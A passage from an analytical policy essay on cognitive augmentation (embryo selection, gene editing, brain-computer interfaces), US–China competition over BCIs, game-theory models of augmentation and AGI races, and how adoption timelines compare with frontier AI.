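Published estimates differ mostly because they assume different values of R². Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known early estimate in 2014, in work that MIRI's *New Paper* announced. They estimated a gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos, which the formula gives when R² is 0.5. A score would then predict half of all variation in IQ, far more than any existing score does. Using data available in 2016 and 2017, Gwern calculated an upper bound of 9 points for scores that use common genetic variants, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*.

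Later work lowered the estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) found a gain of about 2.5 points, assuming five embryos and the polygenic scores then available. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* describes five embryos as typical for one IVF cycle. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev puts the ceiling at 6 points from ten embryos, and notes that a person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points when they retake a test a month later.

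| Estimate | Variance predicted | Embryos | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | About 4% (implied by the formula) | 5 | 2.5 points |
| Worked example | 10% | 10 | 5 points |
| The Infinitesimal (ceiling) | 14% | 10 | 6 points |
| Gwern (ceiling) | 33% | 10 | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 10 | 11.5 points |

The worked example overstates the gain from the scores that academics have published. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) used data from a long-running study of twins in England and Wales. Its score predicted 8 per cent of the variance in young adults' cognitive ability, but the score's effect was only about half as strong when non-identical twins were compared with each other. Among unrelated people, the score partly reflects family background, such as parents' education and income, which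 is the same for all of a couple's embryos. After adjusting for this difference, choosing among ten embryos would yield a gain of about 2.5 points.

One commercial developer claims much better results. It says its score predicts 16 per cent of the variance on a short reasoning test and loses only about an eighth of its effect within families. If so, the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 points, or 7 after correcting for the unreliability of such a short test. The developer keeps its method secret to protect the product, so outsiders cannot verify the claim.

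Individual families could gain much less than any of these averages. Height is easier to predict than IQ, yet when Karavani and colleagues examined large families, the child with the highest polygenic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them. Carmi Lab adds that older women produce fewer embryos and that parents who also select against disease gain less on IQ. The scores are also considerably less accurate for people without European ancestry. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports warnings from professional societies that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use.

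A 5-point gain in IQ could still matter if everyone had it, because raising a population's average from 100 to 105 would roughly double the share of people above 130. But in the United States, only about one birth in forty follows IVF. If all those parents selected embryos for IQ and their children gained 5 points, the national average for that generation would rise by about an eighth of a point. A rival government would have trouble measuring a change that small and would have little reason to fear it.

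### Routes to strong augmentation

Ordinary embryo selection cannot produce a gain of 30 IQ points. With a genetic score that predicts 10 per cent of the variance in IQ, a couple would need more embryos than the number of people who have ever lived. Even with Shulman and Bostrom's near-perfect score, they would need about 20,000.

Iterated embryo selection could overcome this limit. In each round, technicians would pick the best embryos, grow stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these into new embryos. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds might raise IQ by up to 65 points and ten rounds by up to 130, though diminishing returns would probably reduce both figures. A 30-point gain would take about six rounds at 5 points a round, or twelve at 2.5 points.

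The main obstacle, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs made this way, but nobody has shown that the process can produce a healthy human child, let alone after several rounds. Each round could also introduce new mutations, and the genetic score would be less reliable the more the embryos differed genetically from the people whose DNA researchers used to build it.

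Chromosome selection might need only one round. A person has two copies of each of 23 chromosomes and normally passes on a random mixture of each pair. If technicians could choose the better copy of each chromosome from both parents, they would make 46 choices between two options. Assuming the chromosomes are equal in size, this would raise the child's predicted IQ by about 3.8 standard deviations of the predicted score. If the score predicts 10 per cent of the variance in IQ, each of those standard deviations is 4.7 points. The child would therefore gain about 18 points, compared with 5 from choosing the best of ten embryos. Halving the gain to account for the weakness that Lin and colleagues found leaves 9 points. Nobody has yet assembled a working human egg or sperm from selected chromosomes.

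If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, raising IQ by 30 points through germline editing would take 150 accurate edits in one embryo. Geneticists would also have to know which variants cause differences in IQ, because editing a variant that has no effect would achieve nothing. Current genetic scores can predict IQ without this knowledge, because a variant with no effect predicts it just as well if people usually inherit it along with one that has an effect.

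Adults have fewer options. Gene therapy would have to reach billions of cells in a fully developed brain, and some of the relevant genes probably act before birth. Implants might one day add connections between brain regions, or between different people's brains, but no experiment has raised anyone's general intelligence that way.

Only the genetic routes, therefore, have a quantitative case for strong augmentation. That case assumes that effects measured within the normal range would keep adding up far beyond it. Breeders have pushed some traits in animals and plants well past their original range, so the assumption is not absurd, but nobody has tested it in people.

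### AI models and AI tools

Frontier AI has already made the kind of progress that people only hope for from these routes. In late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A company can run thousands of copies of a good model as a team. When it trains a better one, it can replace every copy at once, whereas a couple who select an embryo improve the prospects of one child. Machines are also not limited to the human rate of 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister note that when AI systems play people at the strategy game StarCraft, the organisers have to limit how fast the machines act.

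People can use these models without surgery, which weakens the case for implants in healthy people. Erler and Müller would usually class an AI adviser as a tool rather than an enhancement, because it does part of the work without changing how the person functions.

In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave several hundred professionals realistic writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with the chatbot took 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work 18 per cent higher. The model they used was far weaker than today's. No drug or brain stimulator has had a comparable effect on healthy people's work.

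An implant that connected its owner to an AI model would add little to what the owner could already do with the model. Someone who spends ten minutes of each hour giving instructions to a model would save five minutes if an implant let them do it twice as fast. They would still need the other fifty minutes to decide what they wanted and to read the model's replies. An implant would add more for some people, such as a pilot whose hands are busy or a patient who cannot speak. But Zheng and Meister point out that most paralysed people can hear and talk, so they could direct a computer or a robot with a few spoken words.

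AI tools do not replace everything that supporters of augmentation want, though. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want people who can check an AI's answer to the alignment problem for themselves. A better brain-computer link would not help, because the answer would be hard to understand however fast it arrived. Strong genetic augmentation might help, if it works.

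## Whether states are competing as they do over AI

Governments can start racing for a technology long before it works, so today's small gains do not rule out a race. The United States and China both treat BCIs as strategically important, and officials in each want their country to lead. So far, they are competing mostly over medical devices and the companies that make them. They are competing much less over embryo selection and gene editing, although there is a better case that these genetic methods could greatly increase intelligence.

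### China's plan for 2030

In July 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and six other government bodies issued a joint strategy for the industry, *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025). Its goals for 2027 are for Chinese electrodes, chips and complete devices to match advanced foreign products, and for factories, hospitals and consumers to adopt them faster. By 2030, China should have two or three globally influential BCI companies, supported by smaller specialist firms, and rank among the world's leaders. The signatories include the medical products regulator, the health commission and the body that supervises state-owned companies, so the agencies that approve devices and those that could put them to use are working towards the same dates.

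Local governments and hospitals have their own targets. China Daily's *Shanghai gears up to sharpen BCI edge* (2026) describes a cluster called Neuro Space, which opened in June 2025 and is supposed to house ten leading companies by 2030. China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026) reports that top hospitals across China should begin pilot use of a Chinese-designed system by 2027. In November 2026 the industry ministry announced a new working group on BCI standards. The News International's *Who will lead the Brain-Computer Interface race?* (2026) presented this as a contest with Neuralink, which had just received FDA approval for a pivotal trial in people with ALS.

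Much of this is ordinary industrial policy, and China has a strong medical reason for it. Cases of age-related neurological disorders have risen by 42 per cent since 1990 and reached 468 million in 2021, according to *China ramps up brain computer interface push* (Ruberry, 2026). The government subsidises BCI start-ups and has approved a series of devices this year, including the world's first implant for commercial use.

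China's ambitions for BCIs appear to go beyond treating disease. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes in *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* that China's 2017 AI plan announced the goal of "merging" human and machine intelligence. CSET also finds that Chinese researchers and their funders regard cognitive augmentation as a primary goal, although much of their work addresses disease. Either goal would be hard to achieve.

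### The American case for leading

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to review how biotechnology affects national security. In September 2026 its staff published *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which argues that the United States should try to lead in BCIs and predicts that the leading country will have a strategic advantage in health, the economy and national security.

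The paper starts with how BCIs could help some of the more than three billion people with neurological conditions move or communicate. BCIs could also improve soldiers' abilities and let an operator control a swarm of drones "at the speed of thought". NSCEB's staff regard brain data as a strategic resource for training AI models, and note that China has no privacy or security rules specific to such data, which might otherwise slow its companies down. They also fear that the United States will lose its influence over the technical and ethical direction of later devices if rivals drive innovation.

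The staff believe that American institutions are wasting an early lead. At least six federal bodies fund or regulate BCIs without a shared plan. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main public programme for brain research, has fallen by about half in three years. The FDA can take 12 to 18 months to review a new implant, and public health insurance has no active arrangement to pay for implants once they are approved. Laboratories are also short of monkeys for testing implants, and China has historically been the main supplier.

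To fix this, the paper proposes a national coordinating office, better access to biological data and a research programme on problems such as failing electrodes and short battery life. A single ethics board would review each multi-hospital trial, and the FDA would explain more clearly what evidence it expects. Including BCIs in RAPID, a new federal programme, might cut the wait between approval and national insurance coverage from about a year to two months. The staff say trials can be faster without lowering the FDA's standards for safety and effectiveness. All their proposals are domestic, and none involves an agreement with China.

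Patients would benefit from most of these reforms. The evidence for a strategic contest is weaker, partly because of who produced it. NSCEB (2026) describes its purpose as advancing and securing biotechnology for American national security, so a call for restraint would have been surprising. Its staff drew on a meeting with academics, officials, companies and investors, and the companies and investors would profit from faster approval and public payment. The staff's recommendations are not necessarily the commission's official position, but *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports much the same argument from the commission's chair, Senator Todd Young.

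The paper cites no measured military gain from BCIs. It does not estimate how many drones an operator could control with one, or compare the result with a joystick and a good autopilot. Its two references on drone swarms are a 2019 magazine article and Gielas's essay, which calls for more debate on rules. The claim about AI is also untested, since the paper does not estimate how much brain data would improve a model. The paper says that new neurological treatments have a 5.9 per cent chance of approval and take 11.1 years on average, but these figures are doubtful because they come from a report on drug development.

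On health grounds, the United States also has little reason to fear a Chinese success. If a Chinese implant helps a paralysed person in Shanghai to use a computer, nobody in Chicago is worse off, and American patients might eventually use the same device. Dependence on a foreign supplier could still create problems with data security or spare parts. Those are good reasons to inspect imports and keep some domestic manufacturers, but the United States could do both without leading the world in the technology.

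### What armed forces are doing

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has explored ways of linking brains and machines since the 1970s. It now funds work on managing soldiers' mental workload, helping them spot targets and supporting their decisions. In *Neurotechnology and international security* (2022), the political scientist Margaret Kosal and Joy Putney describe an early demonstration in 2015 in which a woman with quadriplegia used a BCI to fly a simulated F-35 fighter. They also report that the head of a Chinese military science commission has called hybrid human-machine intelligence the highest form of future intelligence.

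UNIDIR finds, however, that military work is still exploratory and mostly confined to the laboratory. It considers uses in medical care, recruitment and training realistic in the near term. A training system might, for example, read a recruit's concentration and adjust the difficulty of an exercise. Researchers are also studying headsets that warn of fatigue in combat, and "brain prints" that would confirm a person's identity before giving them access to classified files. If BCIs reach the battlefield, special forces will probably use them first.

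UNIDIR still expects states to feel growing pressure to keep pace with rivals, which could start an "enhancement race". Civilian companies are improving the technology quickly, and an army that ignores it risks having less capable technology than is sold commercially. UNIDIR also warns that a division between "neuro-capable haves and have-nots" could intensify an arms race. These expectations come from conference speakers, and the report does not identify a programme that one country started because of another's.

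Rivals may struggle to judge each other's intentions because military brain research often begins with treatment for injured soldiers. Decoding brain signals to move a veteran's prosthetic arm involves much of the same work as decoding them to let a healthy soldier control a robot, so a general who reads about a foreign programme might reasonably think it is meant for either purpose.

### Predicting which country adopts first

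Kosal and Putney tried to forecast whether the United States or China would be first to adopt BCIs widely for commercial and military use. They compared the countries on several indicators and grouped most of the indicators under two hypotheses. The United States would be first if research capacity mattered most, and China would be first if government and culture did.

| Indicator | United States | China | Country it favours |
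|---|---|---|---|
| National brain project | $6 billion, 2013–2025 | $1 billion, 2016–2030 | United States |
| Share of BCI market | About 40% for North America | Asia-Pacific forecast to grow fastest | United States |
| Patents filed since 2010 | 87,324 | 82,356 | Almost equal |
| Goals of brain project | Basic research and medicine | Medicine and brain-machine intelligence | China |
| Culture | More individualist | More collectivist, longer-term outlook | China |
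| Monkeys in breeding colonies | 30,000–40,000 | About 300,000 | China |

To choose between the hypotheses, Kosal and Putney looked at who was already using the devices. Schools in both countries had tried headsets that measure attention. Chinese state-owned power and rail companies had also reported using them to monitor workers, but there were no similar reports from American employers that they could find. Kosal and Putney took this as an early sign that China would adopt BCIs first. They said information about Chinese spending was limited and better data might change their conclusion.

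The method is fragile. It assumes that a country with more early users will stay ahead, and it relies on a few media reports of headsets that may not work well. The cultural scores come from surveys of general attitudes, and the studies that linked them to technology adoption were about products such as mobile phones.

Four years later, the forecast looks partly right. China approved a commercial implant first, and NSCEB credits the kind of government coordination that Kosal and Putney had emphasised. The American advantage in public funding has also shrunk. But the Chinese implant restores hand movement to people with spinal cord injuries, which is far from widespread use, let alone use by healthy people. The approval was also a decision by regulators, so it does not show whether Chinese consumers are more willing to wear such devices. The military part of the forecast cannot be judged yet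 because armies everywhere are still experimenting.

### Why two states might both build

A security dilemma can lead two states into a race that neither wants. Suppose states A and B must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build a military augmentation programme. A higher number means a better outcome for that state.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
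| A builds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. Building is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to refrain would not solve it, because each state would still gain by breaking the promise.

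Now suppose the technology is less useful, so that a state building alone gets only 2. If B refrains, A does better by refraining too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual restraint becomes stable, since neither state gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual building is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to build is still better off building, which gets it 1 instead of 0.

The outcome then depends on trust. Let p be the probability A assigns to B refraining. Refraining gives A an average of 3p, while building gives it 2p + (1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half, so A should refrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. A state needs less trust in its rival when it has less to gain by cheating. If a lone builder got only 1, for example, the threshold would fall to one third.

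A state also loses less by going without a weak technology. If a lone builder gets 2 and its rival also gets 2 instead of 0, each state does better by refraining whatever the other does, and no treaty is needed. Today's headsets and drugs are probably close to this case, because they add so little.

Implants for healthy soldiers could bring a somewhat larger gain, but an army has to weigh that against the risks of surgery, the cost of maintenance and the chance that the device fails within a year. For now, a state that was the only one to build them would seem to gain little. It would gain considerably more from an implant that let one operator do the work of twenty.

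Strong genetic augmentation could bring a much larger advantage, but only after decades. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives in 25 years is worth about 30 per cent of the same benefit today, and few leaders expect to be in office that long. But the delay could also make a race worse. A rival that waited for proof in the form of unusually able teenagers would be more than a decade behind and could not catch up by spending more. A government that took the technology seriously would therefore have to react to early laboratory results, while the evidence was still poor.

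Secrecy makes distrust more likely, because a state that cannot see its rival's programme has to guess. An army could hide a few hundred soldiers with implants more easily than a government could hide the genetic selection of many thousands of children. Genetic selection may be both the larger long-term danger and the easier one to detect, which would give rivals some chance to negotiate before either gained an advantage.

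The original table leaves out the benefits to patients. Both countries might gain more from developing medical BCIs than from mutual restraint, because competition would speed up treatments. Preventing such a race would then do harm. A restriction makes sense only for military uses that leave both sides poorer and no safer.

### Comparing the race to build AI

The incentives to race are stronger for AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a normal pace and accelerating by giving up some safety work. Each weighs the advantage of being first against the risks of haste. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage is larger. Larger risks make cooperation more stable, much as cutting the lone builder's payoff from 4 to 2 does, but the countries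 may still accelerate.

The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI and that both countries see the risks the same way. Neither assumption fits augmentation well. Several countries could run embryo-selection programmes at once, and one country's success would not stop another's.

Some writers deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. One reason for doubt is that the winner might lose control of its AI. If that would be a disaster for everyone, a state could gain by stopping even if its rival did not trust it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding such shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

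This difference weakens the case for joint governance. States have much to gain from getting ahead in AI, but if the warnings are right, they also risk a shared disaster, which gives them a selfish reason to stop. Present-day BCIs carry no reward or risk on that scale. A negotiator could tell rival governments that reckless AI development might kill their own citizens, but could hardly make the same argument about a brain implant that helps a drone pilot.

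Far more money also goes into AI than into BCIs. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 projection of $200 billion a year in private AI investment. According to Kosal and Putney, the BRAIN Initiative had awarded $1.9 billion in grants by 2021, of which only about $21 million went directly to BCIs. Private and military money would add a lot to the BCI figure, but even a hundred times $21 million is only about 1 per cent of the AI investment projected for a single year.

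AI also has a larger number of serious competitors than BCI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. A market report from 2020, used by Kosal and Putney, listed five leading BCI companies, four in the United States and one in Australia. China's expansion has since changed that list, but there are still few organisations able to build a good implant, which should make rules easier to negotiate.

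The largest difference may be what the winner gets. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, so that a short lead becomes decisive. A company that leads in BCIs may gain customers, patents and influence over technical standards, but its implants do not design better implants, and competitors can learn from its mistakes. Augmented scientists might eventually create a similar loop, but each cycle could take a generation.

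Rendall and colleagues warn that a rival may win an AI race, that the race may cause a war, and that humanity may lose control of the technology. The first two dangers could also apply to strong augmentation. A state that expected a rival to become permanently superior might attack before that happened, though the long delay would give diplomats more time to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues find less of a parallel to loss of control in past arms races, and it is also much less plausible for implants or modestly enhanced people.

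They also doubt that the AI race is as advanced as many Americans believe. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and Washington has let some advanced chips go to China despite its talk of winning. Rendall and colleagues worry that the story of a race could become true if China's leaders come to believe it. American warnings about BCIs carry a similar risk, since a Chinese official who reads that brain implants are essential to military power may conclude that China needs military ones. But the commercial rivalry is real. China's strategy openly seeks a leading position in brain-machine technology, and MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reads it the same way.

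### Keeping up with other people

Individuals can face the same trap as states. Two equally able students competing for one university place would each prefer that neither took a risky drug, but if one takes it, the other may feel forced to follow. If both take it, their chances are equal again, and both have accepted the side effects.

In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch called goods of this kind positional, because their value depends on having more than other people. If a child of average ability gains 5 IQ points and no one else does, the child moves from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. If almost every other child then gains 5 points, the first child returns to about the 50th percentile, and a child of average ability whose parents refused the procedure falls to about the 37th. That child has lost rank without any change in ability, and the parents may choose the procedure for their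 next child.

Only part of the gain from an enhancement disappears when everyone has it. A doctor who reasons better makes fewer mistakes, which helps patients even if every other doctor improves too. In a selective examination, nearly all of the gain disappears, because the number of places stays the same however well the candidates do. Whether a government should discourage an enhancement depends partly on which kind of use drives demand. A drug that people take mainly to pass entrance exams is a poor candidate for subsidy, but one that helped researchers find new treatments might be a good one.

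People's stated attitudes may not reliably predict how they would behave under this pressure. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey that Kosal and Putney cite, 66 per cent of American respondents did not want a BCI to enhance their brains. Some of them might still accept one if their colleagues did. Kosal and Putney also cite research suggesting that Chinese users pay more attention to what their peers do, while Americans care more about whether a product is useful. A device could therefore spread through imitation in China even if it did little for its users.

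Parents face a harder choice than students or workers, because those who decide against embryo selection cannot change their minds once the child is born. A student can stop taking a drug after the exam, and a worker can usually copy a colleague's new AI tool the same day. Fear of falling behind could therefore persuade many parents to pay for a small and uncertain gain, and clinics would profit from that fear whether or not their predictions were accurate.

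Governments can address most of this pressure through domestic law. They can ban a drug in competitive exams, stop employers from rewarding staff who accept an implant, or fund access for poorer families. They would need foreign cooperation if they feared that another country's population was pulling ahead. In that case, a government might welcome competition among its own parents and students, since it would raise the country's average ability without an official programme that a rival could object to.

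## How fast the technologies develop and spread

Implants and genetic methods develop and spread more slowly than AI because they change the body, whereas a worker can adopt a colleague's AI tool in a day. Improving a frontier AI system, putting the new version to use, and copying a competitor's system each now take months or less. The same steps take years for implants, and a genetic method cannot affect anyone's work until a child has grown up.

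### Two implants since 2023

Surgeons first put NEO and Neuralink's device into people about three months apart. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed NEO, the older design, in 2013 and spent ten years developing it, including tests in pigs. The first patient received it on 24 October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Minimally Invasive Brain Computer Interface helps tetraplegia restore hand functions*. A few months later, NEO's scientists predicted in Global Times' *Chinese scientists make breakthrough in BCI-assisted rehabilitation trial* that it would be on sale within two years. It took about five months longer than that.

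NEO, a brain-computer interface, entered a special review for innovative devices in August 2024, and 32 patients took part in the main trial. China's regulator approved it on 13 March 2026. Four months later, surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted the first one sold, according to Fudan University's *World's First* (2026). Gong's *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved* (2026) reports that the approval covers people aged 18 to 60 who cannot grasp objects because a spinal cord injury in the neck has paralysed all four limbs. By 5 December, 14 people had received a commercial implant, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*.

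Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA gave Neuralink permission for a human trial in May 2023, after rejecting an earlier request. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed in a diving accident, became the first person to receive the company's implant in January 2024. Neuralink had 12 participants by September 2025, 21 by January 2026 and more than 30 by November 2026, when the FDA cleared it to start a pivotal trial in people with ALS. A pivotal trial tests whether a device is safe and effective enough for sale. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and that Neuralink's announcement did not say how many people would take part or for how long.

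AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that the trial will follow participants for 24 months. If that is right, complete results cannot arrive before the end of 2028, and the FDA's review of a new implant can take another 12 to 18 months. Neuralink might apply sooner with partial results, but sales before 2028 look unlikely.

NEO probably reached the market first partly because it does less. Its electrodes lie on the membrane covering the brain, and its software only has to recognise when the user wants to grasp or let go, so that an air-powered glove can make the movement. Neuralink threads 1,024 electrodes into the brain tissue itself, where they can pick up finer signals. An army or a healthy buyer would want those signals, so the implants of most interest for enhancement may also take the longest to get through trials.

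### Why implants spread slowly

Fourteen implants in just under five months is about three a month. China has roughly 90,000 new spinal cord injuries a year, according to *全球首例获批植入式脑机接口NEO完成商业化手术，面向脊髓损伤患者* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Only some of those patients could use NEO. Participants in its main trial needed a stable condition for at least six months, a working motor cortex and some movement in the shoulders and arms.

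The operation is getting quicker. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) says that surgeons at Huashan can now locate the implantation site in three minutes, down from several hours. The training that follows is harder to shorten. To get good results, patients needed six hours a day for more than a month, or at least 180 hours each, while staff adjusted the decoder to their brain signals. The first recipient did some of this at home, so a therapist does not have to supervise every hour. But a hospital offering NEO still needs neurosurgeons, a rehabilitation team and people to follow each patient for years. An insurance scheme in Shanghai covers the implant, though 虎嗅网 could not establish how much patients would pay themselves.

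More factories would not remove these limits. On 31 December 2025, Musk promised that Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to almost fully automated surgery, as Fierce Biotech reported in *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production'*. Eleven months later, the company had added only about ten participants. Until Neuralink has permission to sell its device, it can implant only as many as its trials allow. Its British trial has room for seven people, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*.

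Manufacturing will matter more after approval, because small production runs keep prices high. China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026) reports that Neuracle, which makes NEO, has promised to reduce its costs so that patients can afford the device. Investors are helping by putting more money into Chinese BCI companies, which raised 9.5 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) by mid-September 2026, nearly four times as much as in all of 2025.

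Competitors can copy an implant faster than hospitals can adopt it. In late 2025, the Chinese company NeuroXess said its wireless implant was only the second in the world with an internal battery (Xu, *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface*). Neuralink had implanted a battery-powered device in its first patient nearly two years earlier. Matching one feature is easier than matching the whole system, but a two-year lead would not give a country lasting superiority.

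Worn devices avoid most of these delays, and a company can improve every headset's software with one update. Yicai Global reports that about 120 people in China have lived with an implanted BCI for more than a month, while at least several hundred thousand patients use devices outside the skull. An employer or an army could buy thousands of headsets within months. Headsets have little effect on ability, so the urgent questions they raise are about privacy and pressure at work.

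### The twenty-year delay

Embryo selection for intelligence could spread much faster than brain implants. Clinics already perform IVF and take cells for genetic testing, so adding a score for predicted intelligence requires little more than data analysis. A competitor with enough genetic data could build a similar score in months. Selecting embryos this way could become common long before anyone knew how well it worked.

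Its effect on the workforce would come much later. A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 20 in 2047 and will probably need several more years of education before doing original research. If every child born from now on benefits, the same number are born each year, and everyone works from age 20 to 65, augmented people would make up 22 per cent of workers after 30 years and half after about 42.

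Benson-Tilsen argues that researchers could improve genetic methods without waiting a generation between attempts. They can already use data from living people to study which genes are associated with higher intelligence, and they can test most of the stem-cell techniques in animals. This shortens the development of a method, but psychologists would have to test children born using it to confirm that it produces a large gain in intelligence. They could not judge its effects on adult character or health for decades.

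### How quickly AI moves

A finished AI model is a file of numbers that its developer can copy to every data centre it uses. Customers reach the new version through the same website or app as the old one. The chips that ran the old model can usually run the new one, so nobody has to fit new equipment for each user. The main limits on how fast a new model spreads are the number of chips, the time the developer spends on safety tests, and the time organisations take to change how they work.

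In November 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Some releases are only small improvements, but each can reach millions of users almost immediately. At the average rate since July, surgeons would have implanted about five NEO devices in the same seven weeks.

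The supply of AI hardware is also growing quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November it estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, partly because newer chips suit that work better. Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

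Rough estimates for the main technologies show how far apart they are:

| Technology | Time to improve it | Time to put it to use | Time to copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Weeks to months | Days, if chips are available | Months |
| Worn BCIs | Months for software, longer for hardware | Months | About a year |
| Implanted BCIs | Several years | Years of trials, then slow adoption by hospitals | About two years for a known feature |
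| Embryo selection | Depends on new genetic data | Months in clinics, then 20 years or more | Months, with similar data |
| Strong genetic augmentation | Unknown, as no method works yet | 20 years or more after a method works | Unknown, plus 20 years or more |

### Does augmentation come too late?

The most common objection to augmentation as a response to AI is that it would take too long. If superintelligence arrives in ten years, a child conceived today will still be in primary school. Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this, writing that genetic methods would be almost useless if AI far more capable than today's arrived within 15 years.

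Methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but he doubts these methods would be faster overall. Nobody knows how to make an adult much more intelligent, so researchers would have to try one idea after another. Each trial might take months or years, and each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take several years. He would change his mind if a government funded a very large programme that tested many approaches at once.

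His main reply is that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so earlier help still counts. A short calculation lies behind his estimate that having augmented people in 40 years instead of 50 could cut the risk by about a percentage point. Suppose superintelligence has a chance h of arriving in any year, provided it has not arrived already. If augmented people could remove the danger as soon as they were ready, the ten years saved would reduce the total risk by:

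(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

This is the chance that superintelligence arrives between those two dates. If the chance of its arrival is 5 per cent a year, this comes to about 5 percentage points. At 10 per cent a year it is about 1 point, and at 20 per cent about one hundredth of a point. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the possibility that AI progress is slow. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance of slow progress, and a yearly risk of 3 per cent in that case, would still put the benefit at about 1.6 points. But if augmented people had only a one-in-ten chance of removing the danger, the benefit would be a tenth of that.

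Events in 2026 favour the objection. One of Benson-Tilsen's reasons for expecting a longer wait is that AI models mostly reuse skills found in human writing and are poor at forming new concepts. In November, however, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a solution to a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The three researchers who posted it wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was also resolved that month with AI's help. Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028.

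Success in mathematics does not prove that superintelligence is close, and Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a much lower standard than superintelligence. AI laboratories might also slow down, as several of their leaders have proposed. It would be unwise to rely on augmented children growing up in time, but funding some of the research is still reasonable for anyone who thinks that superintelligence could be long delayed and that the children would help.

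Timing is a problem for joint governance under either forecast. If superintelligence comes within 15 years, restricting embryo clinics would add almost nothing to a treaty meant to prevent it. If AI takes much longer, governments will have time to negotiate separate rules for augmentation. The exception is a long halt to AI development, which augmented researchers could eventually undermine. Even then, governments would have about two decades' notice from the birth of the first augmented children.

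### How AI could speed up neurotechnology

These forecasts could be wrong if AI makes neurotechnology develop much faster. AI has already improved the decoding of brain signals. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink trained an AI model on 50,000 hours of brain signals and cut calibration time several-fold. In *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, Chu credits advances in AI with helping to move BCIs from theory towards clinical use.

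Improving decoders still requires recordings from people. Fifty thousand hours is almost six years of continuous recording, and collecting an hour of real signals from a new patient takes an hour, however much compute is available. More recipients would supply more data, but hospitals control how quickly the number of recipients grows.

AI could also help to design electrodes, chips and surgical robots. NEO was in development for ten years before its first patient, and was first sold less than three years after that. If AI had shortened the first stage to one year, the whole process would have taken under four years instead of nearly 13. One year is probably too optimistic, since the ten years included animal tests, but AI could still save a lot of time before human trials begin. It might also stop weak designs from reaching trials.

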